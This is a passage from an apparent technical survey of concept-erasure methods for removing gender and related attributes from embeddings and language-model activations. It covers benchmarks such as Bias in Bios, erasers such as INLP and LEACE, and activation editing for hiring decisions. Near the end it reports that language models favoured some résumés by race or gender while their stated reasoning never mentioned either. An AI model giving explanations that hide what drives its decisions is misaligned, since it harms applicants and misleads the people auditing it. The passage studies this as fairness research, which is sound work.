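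Saillenfest reports a WordSim-353 score of 0.71 for MUtE, slightly above the original 0.70. In the same experiments, FaRM scored 0.53 and KRaM 0.33. KRaM's designers had reported 0.48, and the table gives 0.58, so KRaM's score varies by 0.25 between studies. This variation is larger than most of the differences between methods, so a ranking based on one set of runs isn't very reliable.

MUtE's high score is also odd because the method replaces most of each word's closest neighbours. Saillenfest found that MUtE kept 19% of the closest 1%, compared with 13% for FaRM and 10% for KRaM, yet its embedding still matches human judgements as well as the original does. This may be because MUtE gives every coordinate the same spread, which changes all the cosines and may improve some of them. Such a gain could hide a loss from the erasure. Running MUtE with all words in a single class would show how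 much of the score comes from this reshaping alone.

INLP had earlier produced a similar gain, raising the SimLex-999 score from 0.373 to 0.489. Ravfogel and colleagues suggested that removing gender explained the gain, while Haghighatkhah and colleagues traced most of it to the smaller number of dimensions. The LEOPARD results partly fit the second explanation. The WordSim-353 score rises to 0.73 with 275 dimensions left, but falls to 0.65 with 225.

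FaRM's result makes the first explanation, that removing gender brings the vectors closer to human judgment, look weaker. FaRM leaves much less gender for a neural network to find than INLP does, so by that explanation it should have raised the SimLex-999 correlation more. Instead, it lowered the correlation from 0.374, nearly the same starting score as INLP's, to 0.242. If removing gender does help, the benefit must be smaller than the damage FaRM does elsewhere.

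### Stereotype or sense

A lower similarity score could partly reflect the removal of stereotypes, which is the purpose of debiasing. If people rate "nurse" and "housekeeper" as similar partly because they associate both with women, erasing that association will make the word representations match those ratings less closely.

Chowdhury and Chaturvedi's other results suggest that much of what FaRM removes is ordinary meaning. The correlation on SimVerb-3500, a list of verb pairs, fell from 0.226 to 0.140, proportionally more than on WordSim-353. Stereotypes about men and women seem unlikely to account for a drop of more than a third. When the vectors were used to label parts of speech, the F-score fell from 95.2% to 93.0%. Accuracy in telling positive film reviews from negative ones fell from 80.9% to 74.6%. Information about gender might help a little with film reviews, but it should hardly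 matter for labeling parts of speech.

A neural network predicts gender with nearly the same accuracy after FaRM, KRaM, or the combination of LEACE and LEOPARD, but the three preserve different amounts of similarity. If removing gender made the whole loss unavoidable, all three should have lost about the same amount, so at least part of the loss under FaRM and KRaM must come from how they move the word vectors.

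An eraser can damage word meaning without removing gender information. Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues tried several erasers that estimate and reduce the information shared between vectors and labels. One, based on an estimator called KNIFE, lowered gender accuracy to 50.2% and the WordSim-353 score to 0.10. Another, based on CLUB, destroyed nearly all the similarity that people recognize, lowering the WordSim-353 score to 0.06, but left gender accuracy at 98.1%.

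The third kind of loss is gender that is part of a word's definition, as in "himself". A debiasing method should keep this information, but a complete eraser has to remove it.

An average over all rated pairs can't separate these losses. One could sort the pairs by β, Bolukbasi and colleagues' measure of gender's share of a similarity, and compare the changes. If an eraser mainly removes stereotypes, pairs like "receptionist" and "softball" should move apart while "footballer" and "football" stay close. One could also rerun the eraser with random gender labels as a control. These labels would have nothing to do with meaning, so any drop in similarity would come from the method. FaRM would probably still show a substantial drop, because its objective rewards spreading words out whatever the labels mean.

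## Gender in biographies, where the explicit words stay in the text

The second standard test of erasure concerns the gender of a person, whereas tests on single words concern the gender associations a word has picked up from its contexts. For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to identify people's professions from short online biographies, and compared how often they were right about women and men. The biographies normally keep their names and pronouns, the kind of words that most tests on single words exclude.

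De-Arteaga and colleagues searched Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They kept the 28 most frequent professions, which gave them 397,340 biographies with a median length of 72 tokens (roughly, words). The number per profession ranges from 1,406 for rappers to 118,400 for professors. The researchers took the gender labels from the pronouns, which probably match the gender each person identifies with, because people usually write such biographies themselves, in the third person.

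The classifier receives each biography without its opening sentence, which names the profession. In the paper's invented example, it must identify Nancy Lee as a nurse from a text about her degree and her experience with weight loss surgery and patient support. Recruiting programs perform a similar task when they search the web for candidates. If a program fails to identify someone's profession, that person may never hear about the job.

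### The true-positive-rate gap

The true positive rate for a profession is the share of its members whom the classifier recognizes. The gap is the difference between the rates for women and for men:

gap(y) = P(predicted y | woman, works as y) − P(predicted y | man, works as y)

Suppose the test data contain 1,000 female and 100 male nurses, and the classifier correctly labels 900 of the women and 70 of the men. The rates are 0.9 and 0.7, so the gap is 0.2. Men make up 9.1% of the nurses but only 7.2% of those labeled correctly (70 of 970). De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that the less common gender's share shrinks in this way whenever that gender also has the lower rate. A recruiter who relied on the classifier would choose from a group more unequal than the profession.

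To get a single figure, researchers square the gaps for all 28 professions, average the squares and take the square root. Gaps of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.05 give 0.13, while their plain average is 0.05 because gaps in opposite directions partly cancel. Every profession counts equally, however few biographies it has. The test set, a quarter of the data, has only about 350 rappers. If one in ten were a woman, a single biography would move the women's rate by almost 3 percentage points, so some gap would remain by chance even if the classifier treated everyone alike.

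The gap is also meaningless without the accuracy. A program that predicts "professor" for everyone has a gap of zero in every profession but is right about 30% of the time.

### Scrubbing the text or erasing the vectors

The obvious remedy is to delete the words that indicate gender, which De-Arteaga and colleagues call scrubbing. They removed each person's first name and eleven words: "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms". The list is short compared with those used for word vectors, and words such as "husband" and "mother" stay in the text.

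Scrubbing made the gaps smaller and hardly affected overall accuracy, but the gaps still correlated with the share of women in each profession. The correlation fell only from 0.86 to 0.71 for classifiers that used averaged word vectors, from 0.85 to 0.74 for those that used word counts, and from 0.82 to 0.74 for a recurrent neural network. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare scrubbing to the curtain at a blind orchestra audition, where the sound of a candidate's shoes can still reveal their gender to the jury.

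Erasure leaves the text alone and changes the vector that stands for the whole biography. Ravfogel and colleagues did this in 2020 with INLP, their method of repeated linear classifiers and projections. *LEACE* later did the same with its single calculated projection. In each cell of the table, the figure before erasure comes first:

| Eraser and input | Profession accuracy (%) | Gap | Correlation with share of women |
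|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, word counts | 78.2, 80.1 | 0.203, 0.124 | 0.894, 0.670 |
| INLP, summed word vectors | 78.1, 73.0 | 0.184, 0.089 | 0.896, 0.425 |
| INLP, BERT | 80.9, 75.2 | 0.184, 0.095 | 0.883, 0.470 |
| LEACE, BERT | 79.3, 77.3 | 0.198, 0.084 | 0.867, 0.392 |
| LEACE, BERT, classifier retrained | 79.3, 78.1 | 0.198, 0.158 | not reported |

With word vectors as input, INLP reduced the correlation to 0.425, compared with 0.71 for scrubbing, even though every "she" and "Nancy" was still in the text. This is an advantage for erasure, since a short list of deleted words can't cover everything that indicates gender. But a correlation doesn't measure the size of the gaps, and INLP lowered accuracy by 5 points on this input, which scrubbing did not.

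Some of INLP's improvement may come from poorer vectors. On BERT it used 300 classifiers, enough to remove 300 of the 768 dimensions. A cruder classifier can have smaller gaps without being fairer, as with the one that always predicts "professor". Removing 300 random directions would be an easy control. This concern applies less to LEACE because it removes only one dimension.

The last row is the most worrying. The gap of 0.084 after LEACE seems to come from a profession classifier trained on the original vectors. When *LEACE* retrained the classifier on the erased vectors, accuracy rose by less than a point and the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement. INLP's published procedure includes retraining, so the fairer comparison is probably between its 0.095 and LEACE's 0.158. By that comparison, LEACE reduces the gap much less than INLP does, although it also damages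 the vectors less.

### Gender within one profession

How can a gap come back if no linear classifier can find gender in the vectors? Linear guardedness concerns all the biographies together, while the gap compares men and women within one profession. Suppose there are four women, three of them nurses and one a surgeon, and four men, three of them surgeons and one a nurse. After erasure, each person has a single coordinate:

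| | Nurses | Surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1, 1, 1 | −3 |
| Men | 3 | −1, −1, −1 |

The women and the men both average zero, so the data are linearly guarded in the sense of *LEACE*. Profession is still easy to determine, since all nurses lie above zero and all surgeons below. But among the nurses, the man is at 3 and the women are at 1, so anyone who knows that a person is a nurse can also determine the person's gender. A program that answered "nurse" only above 2 would label the man correctly but none of the three women. Its gap for nurses would be −1, the largest possible, even though the vectors meet the definition of successful erasure.

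He and colleagues proved in November 2026 that some such difference is unavoidable. Take any linear score for being a nurse. Let m be the average score of the surgeons of one gender, d the amount by which nurses of that gender score higher, and π the share of that gender who are nurses. The average for the whole gender is m + πd. Guardedness makes the two averages equal, which gives

m(men) − m(women) = π(women) d(women) − π(men) d(men)

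In the example this is 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 4 = 2, which is how far the men's scores are above the women's in each profession. If women are more often nurses, and the score still separates nurses from surgeons, then men and women can't have the same average score within both professions. Either one gender's scores shift, or the gap between the professions is larger for one gender than for the other.

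He and colleagues distinguish two ways of learning a hidden attribute. The first, *imputation*, is inferring it from the task label alone, as when someone guesses that a nurse is a woman, which is right for three of the four nurses in the example. No eraser can prevent this while the profession stays readable. The second, *conditional leakage*, uses any further information about the attribute in the vector. Their eraser, TC-LEACE, removes the average difference between the groups within each class of the task and does not address imputation.

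The tests of TC-LEACE used photographs of faces and chest X-rays, not biographies. In the X-rays, the task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding the presence of a chest tube, which appears in 39% of the images with a collapsed lung and about 1% of the others. After LEACE, an attacker with only the vectors was worse at detecting tubes than someone who knew only the diagnosis. Protection was still incomplete, because tubes remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. TC-LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic performance lost under LEACE. Its conditional leakage stayed within a set margin of LEACE's, so the demonstrated benefit is that the vectors are more useful, not that they are clearly more private.

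The proof covers tasks with two classes, and the conflict is less absolute with 28 professions. Gender can be linearly hidden overall and within every profession, provided that no linear score rises or falls with the professions' shares of women. An eraser could keep the features that distinguish dentists from accountants if the two professions have the same share of women, but it would have to remove any linear feature that separates mostly female professions from mostly male ones.

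Ravfogel and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in 2020, noting that gender might be hidden in the full dataset but recoverable among nurses alone. So in each round of INLP on the biographies, they trained the gender classifier on one randomly chosen profession. This may be why INLP ends with a smaller gap than LEACE after retraining, although the many dimensions INLP removes could also explain it.

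### Two answers or twenty-eight

A separate problem arises from the number of possible answers. In their work on log-linear guardedness, Ravfogel and colleagues asked whether the predictions of a linear classifier can reveal gender when the vectors themselves don't. ("Log-linear" refers to classifiers such as logistic regression, which turn linear scores into probabilities.)

If linear probes can barely predict gender, a linear classifier with two possible answers must also treat men and women similarly. Suppose that men and women are equally common and that no linear probe predicts gender with more than 52% accuracy. Then the share of women who get the answer "nurse" can differ from the share of men by at most 4 percentage points. If the difference were bigger, one could use the classifier's answer to guess gender with more than 52% accuracy.

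This argument fails when the classifier has more answers to choose from. In the four-cluster example, men are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and women are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A classifier with four answers can give them the scores x + y, −x + y, −x − y and x − y, and choose the highest. Each score is linear and has the same average for both genders. But the answer it chooses shows which quadrant a point is in, and the quadrant determines the gender. The answer can reveal gender because picking the largest of several linear scores is not a linear operation.

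Researchers tested whether classifiers could still reveal gender from BERT vectors of the biographies after applying R-LACE, an eraser trained against a linear predictor. Ordinary profession classifiers, tested on 15 random pairs of professions, revealed little about gender. The researchers then trained classifiers whose answers served only to convey gender, and four to eight possible answers were enough to recover it almost completely.

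That result shows what an adversary could do, but not that a normal classifier with 28 professions would do the same by accident, because the multiclass experiment used only the artificial answers. Earlier work, including the 2020 paper on INLP, relied on the assumption that a linear layer on top of guarded vectors can't use gender, and the result shows that this assumption is false.

### Keeping the information for a task

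LEACE changes the vectors as little as possible, regardless of the task they will be used for. In 2025, *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* introduced SPLINCE, which adds the condition that the covariance between the vectors and the task label must stay exactly the same.

Suppose in two dimensions the covariance with gender points along (1, 0) and the covariance with being a professor points along (1, 1). A plain projection turns (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂), which shrinks the covariance with "professor" to (0, 1). SPLINCE turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₂, x₂), which sends (1, 0) to zero, as erasure requires, and leaves (1, 1) unchanged.

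The second coordinate now appears twice, so SPLINCE preserves no information that the plain projection loses. The paper proves more generally that a linear classifier retrained without regularization makes the same predictions after SPLINCE as after LEACE. The predictions can differ with regularization, which penalizes large weights. To obtain the score x₂, a classifier needs the weights (0, 1) after the plain projection but only (½, ½) after SPLINCE. The sum of the squared weights is half as large after SPLINCE, so the penalty discourages the classifier less from using the remaining task information. The choice of projection also matters if the classifier isn't retrained.

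The task in the biography test was to tell professors from everyone else. The researchers made male professors and female non-professors more and more common in the training data, then tested on data in which gender and profession were unrelated. As the correlation in the training data grew, SPLINCE became more accurate than LEACE and SAL, another linear eraser, both overall and for the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy.

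They also applied the erasers to the last layer of Llama models, to remove stereotypes about professions but keep gender that is part of a word's meaning, as in "waitress". In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a one-unit rise in a profession's stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59. The factor was 0.85 after LEACE and 0.79 after SPLINCE, so both removed the stereotype and slightly reversed it. For factual gender, the factor went from 15.7 to 12.1 with LEACE and to 24.3 with SPLINCE, so SPLINCE increased this model's reliance on factual gender rather than just preserving it. In Llama 3, the factor for factual gender fell from 19.0 to 13.4 with SPLINCE and to 7.7 with LEACE.

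To do this, SPLINCE has to move the vectors further than the plain projection does. In the small example, its mean squared change is twice as large if the two coordinates are uncorrelated and vary equally. The user must also choose the task in advance, so the vectors may suit other purposes less well. SPLINCE also can't prevent conditional leakage, as He and colleagues show. If a task with two classes is correlated with gender, and the method keeps the task's covariance while hiding gender overall, gender must remain detectable within at least one of the classes.

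### Nonlinear erasers in 2026

Nonlinear classifiers can still predict gender after linear erasure, and the earlier nonlinear erasers only partly solved this. On the biographies, Akbari and colleagues found that the best of them still left gender accuracy 8 points above chance with ordinary BERT vectors, and 14 points above chance with BERT fine-tuned to predict professions.

Their own method, Obliviator (March 2026), minimizes a measure of dependence called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. For n biographies it is

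HSIC = (1/n²) trace(KHLH)

where K contains the similarity of every pair of vectors, L records which pairs share a gender, and H subtracts the averages. HSIC is large if people with similar vectors tend to have the same gender. Over a whole population, and with a suitable measure of similarity, it is zero only if the vectors and gender are independent. With two genders it is proportional to MMD², the quantity that LEOPARD minimizes, but Obliviator isn't limited to projections. It works in rounds:

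1. Train a small network to reduce the HSIC between its output and gender. At the same time, keep the HSIC high between its output and the original vector, the vector from the previous round and, in the supervised version, the profession.
2. Compute new features of the output that covary strongly with the information to be kept and have no covariance with gender.
3. Pass these features to a new network, and stop when nonlinear probes are close to chance.

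Simai and colleagues published a simpler method in October 2026. An encoder turns the vector x into an erased vector z, and a decoder rebuilds x as closely as possible from z and the gender label c. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus λ × HSIC(z, c), where λ sets the weight given to erasure. Because the decoder receives the gender separately, gender can be removed from z without making x harder to rebuild. Training uses no profession labels.

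The following figures, all from Simai and colleagues, compare the two methods at about the same level of gender accuracy. The lower figures for Obliviator on BERT and its higher ones come from the versions without and with profession labels:

| Vectors from | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy, October eraser (%) | Profession accuracy, Obliviator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56 | 74 | 56–61 |
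| GPT-2 | 58 | 70 | 56–65 |
| DeepSeek | 57 | 76 | 50–70 |
| LLaMA | 63 | 81 | 66–74 |

A gender accuracy of 56% is roughly chance here, because the two genders aren't equally common. In the LLaMA row, a probe can still detect some gender information, so the result is less of a success than its 81% suggests.

Akbari and colleagues attribute the accuracy lost with Obliviator to protecting against nonlinear classifiers. The October results show that much of the loss came from Obliviator itself. On BERT, the newer method keeps 18 points more accuracy than the version of Obliviator that, like it, works without profession labels. Akbari and colleagues had already noticed that the loss was much smaller with DeepSeek's vectors than with BERT's, and concluded that it reflects what a model has learned rather than a fixed link between gender and profession in the world.

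However, some loss is unavoidable because profession correlates with gender. Simai and colleagues prove their guarantee by assuming that everything worth keeping is independent of gender. They call this assumption idealized, and professions clearly violate it. In their simulation, small violations led to small losses.

Even a perfect nonlinear eraser, which makes vectors independent of gender, may not prevent conditional leakage. He and colleagues prove that if the vectors still contain information about a two-class task that is correlated with gender, they must reveal information about gender to someone who knows the task label.

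### Pronouns, stereotypes and fair decisions

The gender labels for these biographies come from the pronouns, so the text practically contains the answer. If a linear probe still falls to chance, an eraser can remove the effect of explicit words from the vector of a whole text. When Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to a classifier based on word counts, it most affected the words "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her". Any stereotypes that the probe could use must have been removed too, but we can't tell from its drop in accuracy how much of the gender information came from them.

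The gap is more informative about stereotypes because it persists after scrubbing, but it may also have other causes. Women and men in the same profession may write about themselves differently, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of LinkedIn in which women were more modest about their accomplishments. A classifier that relies on boasting would then miss more women even without access to gender. To separate these explanations, researchers could swap the names and pronouns in each biography and check whether the predicted profession changes. If the swap made no difference after erasure but the gap remained, the cause would have to be in the rest of the text. Running the erasers on scrubbed biographies would show what they remove besides names and pronouns.

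There is less evidence that the newest erasers make decisions fairer than their accuracy figures suggest. Akbari and colleagues measured fairness on tweets, not on biographies. Simai and colleagues also report a better balance of fairness and accuracy on tweets, but they state that erasure does not guarantee fairness and that incomplete erasure can give a false sense of protection. LEACE's results support that caution, because its gap nearly doubled when the classifier was retrained on the same erased vectors. Anyone who builds a hiring tool on such vectors therefore has to measure the gap again for the finished tool.

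## Whether results on gender hold for other properties and for current language models

Gender is close to the easiest property to erase, so success on it may not carry over to other properties. In several studies that ran the same erasers on gender and another property, the method that did best on gender often did worse than others on the other property. In a language such as Spanish, it is also hard to say what the gender test should measure.

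### Six grammatical properties at once

After their experiment on gender, in which a probe and the neighbour test disagreed, Levy and colleagues tried to remove grammatical information (tense, gender, number, person, case and verb form) from word vectors. They hoped the resulting vectors would help with languages in which a word has many forms, some of which never appear in a program's training data. They used BERT for English and similar models for Spanish and Hebrew.

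INLP removes only one property, but Levy and colleagues extended it to several in two ways. The *regressive* version removes one property and then trains the classifiers for the next on the changed vectors. The *non-regressive* version calculates a projection for every property from the original vectors and applies them all at the end.

This matters when properties overlap. Suppose past and present words differ along (1, 0), and singular and plural words along (1, 1). Removing the tense direction turns the difference in number into (0, 1). The regressive version trains on these changed vectors, so it finds (0, 1) and removes it. The non-regressive version removes (1, 1), which it found in the original vectors, and leaves a difference of (−½, ½) that a probe can still detect. So a linear probe should find less after the regressive version than after the non-regressive one, almost by construction.

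The indicator task uses sets of four words, such as "walked", "hiked", "strolling" and "bumped", where "bumped" is the outlier in meaning and "strolling" in form. A program calculates which word is least similar to the others, so each set shows whether meaning or grammar has more influence on the vectors. For each of the 2,000 sets per language, Levy and colleagues took a word, added two words with similar meanings and one with an unrelated meaning, all in the same grammatical form, and then changed the form of one of the similar words.

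In the next table, the ideal probe score is the score from random guessing. The ideal outlier scores come from replacing every word with its dictionary form, such as "stroll" for "strolling".

| Measure | Language | Original | Regressive | Non-regressive | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average F1 | English | 92.80 | 46.39 | 64.24 | 37.5 |
| | Spanish | 92.99 | 50.32 | 76.88 | 33.89 |
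| | Hebrew | 94.52 | 61.89 | 79.62 | 40.28 |
| Outlier in meaning chosen (%) | English | 77.45 | 41.10 | 88.70 | 87.76 |
| | Spanish | 70.85 | 44.82 | 86.58 | 86.28 |
| | Hebrew | 74.41 | 49.56 | 84.11 | 85.34 |
| Outlier in form chosen (%) | English | 9.40 | 20.20 | 3.60 | 0.16 |
| | Spanish | 14.37 | 17.64 | 4.72 | 0.36 |
| | Hebrew | 8.91 | 15.22 | 3.49 | 0.36 |

In all three languages, the regressive version is better on the probe and the non-regressive version is better on the outlier task. Levy and colleagues conclude that the non-regressive version is the better eraser because it both keeps more meaning and removes more grammar.

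The evidence on meaning is convincing because the non-regressive scores are close to the ideal, but the evidence on grammar is much weaker. A random choice among four words would pick the outlier in form 25% of the time, so an eraser that merely scrambled the vectors would also raise the English score from 9.40 towards 25. The regressive version's 20.20 may therefore reflect damage to the vectors rather than surviving grammar. Levy and colleagues also report how highly the outlier in form ranks among the four words. The non-regressive version brings this score to 50 in English, the same as guessing, which they interpret as almost complete erasure. But with dictionary forms the score is about 27, so grammar still affects the ranking.

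Most likely, the regressive version removed more grammatical information and a lot of meaning with it, while the non-regressive version left grammar detectable but reduced its influence on which words are close together. The two versions are identical for a single property, so a test on binary gender could not have shown that the choice between them matters.

### Dialect and religion

Dialect has two classes, like gender, but it has no word pairs like she–he and woman–man. African American English and Standard American English differ in spelling, grammar and vocabulary throughout a tweet. Religion has a few matching words, such as "church", "mosque" and "synagogue", but five classes would require sets of five matching words. Researchers therefore label whole texts by dialect or religion instead of relying on matching words.

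*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* compares the same erasers on gender in biographies and dialect in tweets. FaRM and KRaM reshape the vectors with neural networks, while LEOPARD uses a projection. The table also shows how well a classifier can still use the erased vectors to identify professions or to tell happy tweets from sad ones. All figures are percentages:

| Eraser | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Dialect accuracy | Sentiment accuracy |
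|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 80.0 | 88.0 | 75.8 |
| FaRM | 58.8 | 55.6 | 53.7 | 73.9 |
| KRaM | 56.4 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 73.9 |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 55.9 | 65.5 | 57.2 | 70.2 |
| Guessing the largest class | 53.5 | 33.5 | 50.0 | not comparable |

On gender, a probe recovers the least information after LEACE followed by LEOPARD, and this combination keeps about 10 points more profession accuracy than FaRM. On dialect, the combination does worse than FaRM and KRaM on both measures, even though it keeps only 15 of 300 dimensions.

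MUtE, the method that reshapes each class separately, shows a similar reversal. Saillenfest reports 70.2% profession accuracy after MUtE, against 55.4% for FaRM and 51.2% for KRaM, but on the tweets MUtE has the lowest sentiment accuracy of the three, at 71.0%. One reason may be that MUtE has to predict a text's class before reshaping its vector. A classifier can predict gender almost perfectly, but with a classifier that is 88% accurate on dialect, MUtE would reshape about one tweet in eight as if it were in the other dialect.

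*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* attributes LEOPARD's weaker result on tweets to the limits of projections when a property has a nonlinear form. But the two tests differ in model and data as well as in the property. The biographies' vectors come from BERT, and the tweets' vectors come from DeepMoji, a model fine-tuned for sentiment. The tweets are balanced, with equal numbers of happy tweets in each dialect, whereas profession correlates with gender in the biographies.

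Akbari and colleagues tested the removal of both dialect and gender from BERT vectors and found them about equally hard to remove. The best of the earlier erasers left dialect 9 and 12 points above chance in two sets of tweets and gender 8 points above chance in the biographies. The earlier erasers included FaRM and KRaM, which had left dialect less than 4 points above chance in DeepMoji vectors, but Akbari and colleagues also used a stricter test, taking the highest score from several nonlinear probes. With GPT-2 vectors of the biographies, FaRM and KRaM reduced profession accuracy nearly to chance. The model that produces the vectors seems to matter at least as much as the property being removed.

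The effect of erasing a property also depends on how strongly the property correlates with the task. Akbari and colleagues varied this correlation, for example by making 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones African American English. The more skewed the sample, the more sentiment accuracy they lost by erasing dialect. The same would probably happen with any property that varied as much by profession as gender does.

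Saillenfest tested MUtE on religion, using about 96,000 online comments with five labels. MUtE lowered a neural network's accuracy to that of always guessing the most common label. This is encouraging, since most methods have been tested on only two or three classes. But if one religion dominates the data, accuracy can miss much of the information that remains. A clue that raises the probability of a rare religion from 2% to 20% is very informative, but it doesn't affect accuracy because the best guess is still the common religion.

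### Languages with grammatical gender

Every Spanish noun is masculine or feminine, including nouns for things, and the words around it change to match. "El niño pequeño" is the small boy and "la niña pequeña" is the small girl. A feminine noun for an object therefore appears with the same articles and adjective endings as nouns for women. Word vectors are learned from these surrounding words, so they reflect grammatical gender too. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) found that this effect was larger than the stereotypes researchers usually look for. Replacing each word in the training text with its dictionary form may weaken both the grammatical effect and the stereotypes.

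*Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (2019) separates the gender of people from grammatical gender by finding a direction for each. The direction for the gender of people is the main component of the differences between word pairs, as in English. A noun such as "water" has no partner in the other grammatical class, so the paper finds the grammatical direction by training a model to predict nouns' grammatical gender. The model is 92% accurate in Spanish and 83% accurate in French. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) studies the same problem for word vectors that depend on the sentence.

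The English test divides words into those that are gendered by definition and those that aren't, and Spanish nouns don't fit these two groups. "Geometría" is grammatically feminine, but its definition has nothing to do with women, so the test would count its female association as unjustified bias even though it isn't a stereotype. Exempting every word with a grammatical gender would leave no nouns to test. "Enfermera" means a female nurse, so its gender is part of its definition, and any stereotype shows up only when the word is compared with "enfermero", a male nurse.

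Grammatical gender has already distorted WEAT in Spanish. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* notes that the test's nouns for mathematics, science and the arts are almost all feminine, including "ciencia" (science) and "escultura" (sculpture). The paper's Spanish lists therefore replace many nouns with adjectives in both masculine and feminine forms, such as "científico" and "científica". Levy and colleagues included grammatical gender among the properties they wanted to erase from Spanish, although a method for erasing stereotypes would ideally preserve it.

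### Whether vector scores predict biased applications

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether a lower WEAT score means a fairer application. They trained word2vec and fastText embeddings, measured WEAT, built an application on each embedding and measured how differently it performed for women and men. They then made the embeddings more or less biased and repeated the measurements, training hundreds of models in total.

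They changed the bias in two ways. Before training, they removed either some sentences that fit a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", or some that went against one. After training, they moved the vectors for words such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or further apart. They avoided hard debiasing because they expected it to improve WEAT scores without affecting the application, since it leaves a word's neighbours in place.

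One application worked out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a biased system may link "she" to the nurse, although the farmer is the one screaming. The other application detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. (They didn't use the pronoun task in Spanish, where the grammatical endings give the answer away.)

- On pronouns, the correlation between WEAT and application bias was moderate and positive with word2vec, and not significant with fastText.
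- On English hate speech, they found no overall correlation. For recall, the share of hate speech that the system catches, it was positive when they had moved the vectors and negative when they had removed sentences.
- On Spanish hate speech, no setting gave a positive correlation for gender.

Word2vec and fastText vectors trained on the same English tweets led to opposite gender gaps in hate speech detection, even without any changes to their bias. Precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women with fastText, and 4 points lower with word2vec.

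Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, object that the intrinsic and extrinsic scores often measured different biases. A WEAT score based on words about mathematics and the arts, for example, need not predict an application's mistakes about physicians and secretaries. When they repeated the experiment with word lists drawn from each application's test data, the correlations were moderate to high for some application measures but still weak or absent for others. So part of the original result came from mismatched lists.

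Results for language models similarly depend on the data. Earlier researchers had found a strong correlation between bias in a model's vectors and bias in its applications when they measured both on the same dataset. When *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) measured the vectors on a different dataset, the correlation disappeared, and the vector score accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in application bias (r² = 0.025).

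None of these studies tested the projections that researchers usually evaluate on gender, so they can't show whether INLP or LEACE makes an application fairer. They do show that a general list of gendered words is a poor guide to a particular application. A list built from the application's data is better, but anyone with that data can usually measure the application directly.

### Removing gender inside a language model

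In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) measured bias in language models' decisions about whether to interview job applicants, using pairs of résumés that differed only in the name and pronouns. In a simple version of the task, an instruction not to discriminate removed nearly all bias. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a demand to accept only the top 10%, gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points appeared despite the instruction.

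The gaps favoured women over men and Black over white applicants in every model Karvonen and Marks tested. The preference for women is the opposite of what one would expect from word vectors, where men's names are closer to career words. The gender gaps were generally smaller than the racial ones. The models' explanations didn't reveal the bias. For one model, Karvonen and Marks read the reasoning on 63 résumés for which the decision had changed with the applicant's race or gender, and it never mentioned either.

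They then edited the models' activations, the vectors that a model computes for each token at each of its layers. They estimated a gender direction from short artificial descriptions of people. To do this they took the difference between the mean activations for men and women, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1. With u as this direction, they replaced every activation v by

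v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where b is halfway between the men's and women's average scores on u. If men average 12 and women 10, every activation gets a score of 11. An ordinary projection would set the score to 0, far from what the model normally produces, and in early trials this left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit reduced the gaps in four open models to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all. The direction it used came from artificial descriptions, but the edit also worked on real résumés, so it wasn't simply fitted to the test. Karvonen and Marks report that an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan to remove race from smaller models cut the bias by only about half and generalized poorly to new prompts.

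The edited activations would probably fail the standard gender test. Linear guardedness in the sense of *LEACE* requires the activations for men and women to have the same mean. This edit doesn't generally achieve that, because dividing by the standard deviations turns u away from the difference of means. For example, if the means differ by (2, 2) and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, then u lies along (2, 1), and the edit leaves a difference of (−0.4, 0.8) that a linear probe could use. So a model's decisions can become nearly equal for men and women while a probe can still find gender in its activations. Karvonen and Marks don't try to remove every association with gender, and they expect a model to keep the stereotypical link between nurses and caregiving.

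The edit had side effects. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points in three models and by 3.7 in the smaller Gemma-3. In the realistic task, the smaller Gemma-3's overall acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting the bias, but this increase is too large for that to be the whole explanation. If two groups are the same size, closing a 12-point gap by raising the less favoured group's rate increases the overall rate by only 6 points. Closing gaps of that size for both race and gender would account for 12 of the 13.5 points, so the edit evidently also made this model more lenient.

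Only people with access to a model's internals can edit its representations, so the commercial models in this study (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) were tested only with different prompts. Newer models have since replaced the ones studied.

### Erasure without attribute labels

All these erasers need gender labels for the people in their training data, and companies often don't record gender. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses what people write about themselves. The data come from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where many users have a short "About Me" text. The task is to predict whether other users found an answer helpful.

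The method builds on SAL, which removes the directions in which the vectors covary most with the labels. Shao and colleagues replace the label with a vector h of the user's profile text, and calculate

Ω = (1/n) Σ xhᵀ, summed over all n answers

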